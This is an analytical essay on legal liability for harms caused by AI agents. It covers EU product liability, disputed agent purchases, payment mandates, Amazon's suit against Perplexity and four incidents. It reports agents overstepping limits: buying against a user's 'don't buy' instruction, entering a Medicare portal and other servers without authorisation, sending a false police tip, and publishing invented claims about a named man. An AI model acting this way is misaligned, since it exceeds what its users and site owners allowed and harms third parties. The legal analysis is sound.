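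Even if courts did compensate people for lost attention, hardly anyone would file a claim. At $100 an hour, the two minutes a recipient loses are worth $3.33, and the time lost to all 157 of the Village's acts of kindness is worth about $523. Not compensating such small losses is defensible, since a trial over $3.33 would waste far more time than the email did, but it is harder to defend when there are many agents. The 5,000 agents in the earlier example took up 833 hours of their recipients' time a day, worth more than $83,000, and still no single recipient has a claim worth bringing.

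Clean-up costs can be hard to recover. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act treats the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss if it reaches $5,000 within a year. The trial court in Amazon's case found that the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to block Comet easily passed that threshold. But the Act requires intent. A negligence claim doesn't, though courts often refuse to compensate a financial loss when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. An organisation that spends a week investigating an agent's visit may therefore be unable to recover its costs through either kind of claim. It could argue that a changed file on its server is damage to property, but that argument would be weak for a small test file.

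### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes damage, and the victim doesn't need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. That would help outsiders, who almost never have the agent's logs.

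The directive is much less generous about the fourth premise. Only individuals can claim, for four kinds of damage:

- death or physical injury
- medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally

Purely financial losses don't qualify, which excludes the shops that received wrong orders, the agencies whose servers agents entered and the rental firms that lost their bookings. The students at DataTalks.Club come closest to qualifying, since some of their homework might count as non-professional data. But under the directive's preamble, destroyed data doesn't automatically count as a loss if the victim can get it back at no cost, and the students got theirs back. The rules also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which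 might protect the makers of a program like OpenClaw. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessly run AI.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the user pays first. A bank treats the agent's purchase like one made by a friend to whom the customer lent a card, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. The customer authorised the agent to buy, so the customer is responsible for a wrong choice. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. The article's main source is Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-verification company and so has an interest in presenting the problem as one of verification.

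US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a charge isn't unauthorised if the cardholder gave someone authority to make it. The dispute is then about how far that authority went. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

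Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in 2025, is meant to supply this connection through digitally signed records called mandates. Users sign for the exact contents of the basket if they are present, or sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, if they are away. The signatures reveal any later changes, so the records can prove in a dispute what the user authorised and what information each company received.

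Mandates can't prove that the agent correctly turned a conversation into a set of limits, and they don't determine who gives the money back. In the shirt case, the lack of a mandate would be strong evidence for the user only if the shop had required one. An agent that types a stored card number into an ordinary checkout creates no mandate.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the records of all the companies involved. With such evidence, the agent's provider would be the fairest party to charge for the shirt, because the shop couldn't have known about the instruction and the provider was the only company that could have enforced it.

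### May a website refuse a user's agent?

Amazon's suit against Perplexity tests whether an agent may use a customer's account when the customer has allowed it but the website's owner has forbidden it.

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. Perplexity chose not to send a label identifying the assistant as an AI, which Amazon could have used to block it. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal hacking law and its Californian equivalent, and ordered the company to stay off Amazon's site, as described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

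The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on August 4. Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser would. Its assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, Smith concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

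Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, and on September 10 the appeals court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That is the latest ruling, but the case continues. On September 21 Amazon filed a new complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted.

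For now, a website can refuse agents through its terms and technical barriers, but on these facts it can't use hacking law to enforce the refusal. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant in other ways, such as for negligence, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would be "accessing" the site itself. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far when it introduces the ruling with the claim that no statute lets retailers bar such agents.

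The ruling also moves some responsibility towards users. If the person using an agent is the one who enters a website, then Bird entered the gym's booking system, though he didn't intend to cancel anyone's place. The ruling helps a developer less when it runs an agent for its own purposes, because no customer is using the agent to enter the website.

Amazon's spokesperson said that outside shopping applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Angie Chua and Amanda Stewart wanted Amazon to respect their decisions in the same way.

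### The four premises applied

Anthropic ran the agent that sent the Philadelphia tip, so the first two premises are easy to satisfy. It is a crime in Pennsylvania to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. Sending an agent to random live pages without a rule about forms was arguably careless. A claim would still fail on the fourth premise, because no detective acted on the tip and American courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the cost of their ordinary work.

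Shambaugh has the best legal claim of the four. Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation, and a private person generally has to show only that the publisher was careless about the truth. Letting an agent publish claims about a named man without reading them first looks careless, and leaving them online after complaints looks worse. The invented details might count as false statements of fact, though the opinions about his motives probably wouldn't. In practice, though, he doesn't know whom to sue.

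Amazon operates Buy for Me and chose to list the shops' products, so it can hardly blame the agent for the listings. For a wrong order, it might argue, much as Perplexity did, that the customer was the buyer and the agent only the customer's tool. A shop would have to show that Amazon's checks were inadequate, and would then recover perhaps $32, the amount lost on a disputed sale in the earlier example. A shop that lost a supplier over an unauthorised listing would have a loss worth suing over, but its claim would rest on Amazon's decision to list the goods, not on an agent's mistake.

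OpenAI was both developer and operator when its agent entered the Medicare portal. Australia's offence of unauthorised access requires the person to know the access is unauthorised, so it fits this case no better than the American law does. Running an agent on the live internet without the usual safeguards is decent evidence of negligence. But Services Australia mostly lost staff time and the secrecy of some program files, and a court might not compensate it for those losses. OpenAI's offer of money for Australia's cyber defences may well be worth more than a successful lawsuit would have been.

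### Lawsuits or new rules

The White House wants to rely mostly on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also prefers liability to new rules. After the Philadelphia tip became public, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays.

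The preference for liability over regulation is reasonable in principle. Regulators can't foresee every way an agent might hurt a stranger, while a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for the risks itself. Ferguson adds that established companies would have too much influence over new rules. But the threat of liability works only if victims can win and find it worthwhile to sue, and none of the four cases offers a claim that is both strong and practical to pursue.

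Stanciuc describes two proposals from critics in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This might help future victims in Services Australia's position, but not those in Rob Pike's. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would remove most of the difficulty with the third premise, but it wouldn't by itself make two lost minutes or an unread tip a loss that a court will compensate.

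US law on unwanted telephone calls deals with small losses by letting a person who receives an illegal automated call claim $500 without proving any loss. The same sum for each of the Village's 157 acts of kindness, if all of them were emails that arrived, would come to $78,500 for about five hours of recipients' time. That would have made the operators read the emails first, but it might also have ended a useful public experiment. A smaller fixed sum, payable only after the recipient or a regulator had told the operator to stop, would be easier to justify. Under that rule, Pike could have claimed for a second email but not for the first.
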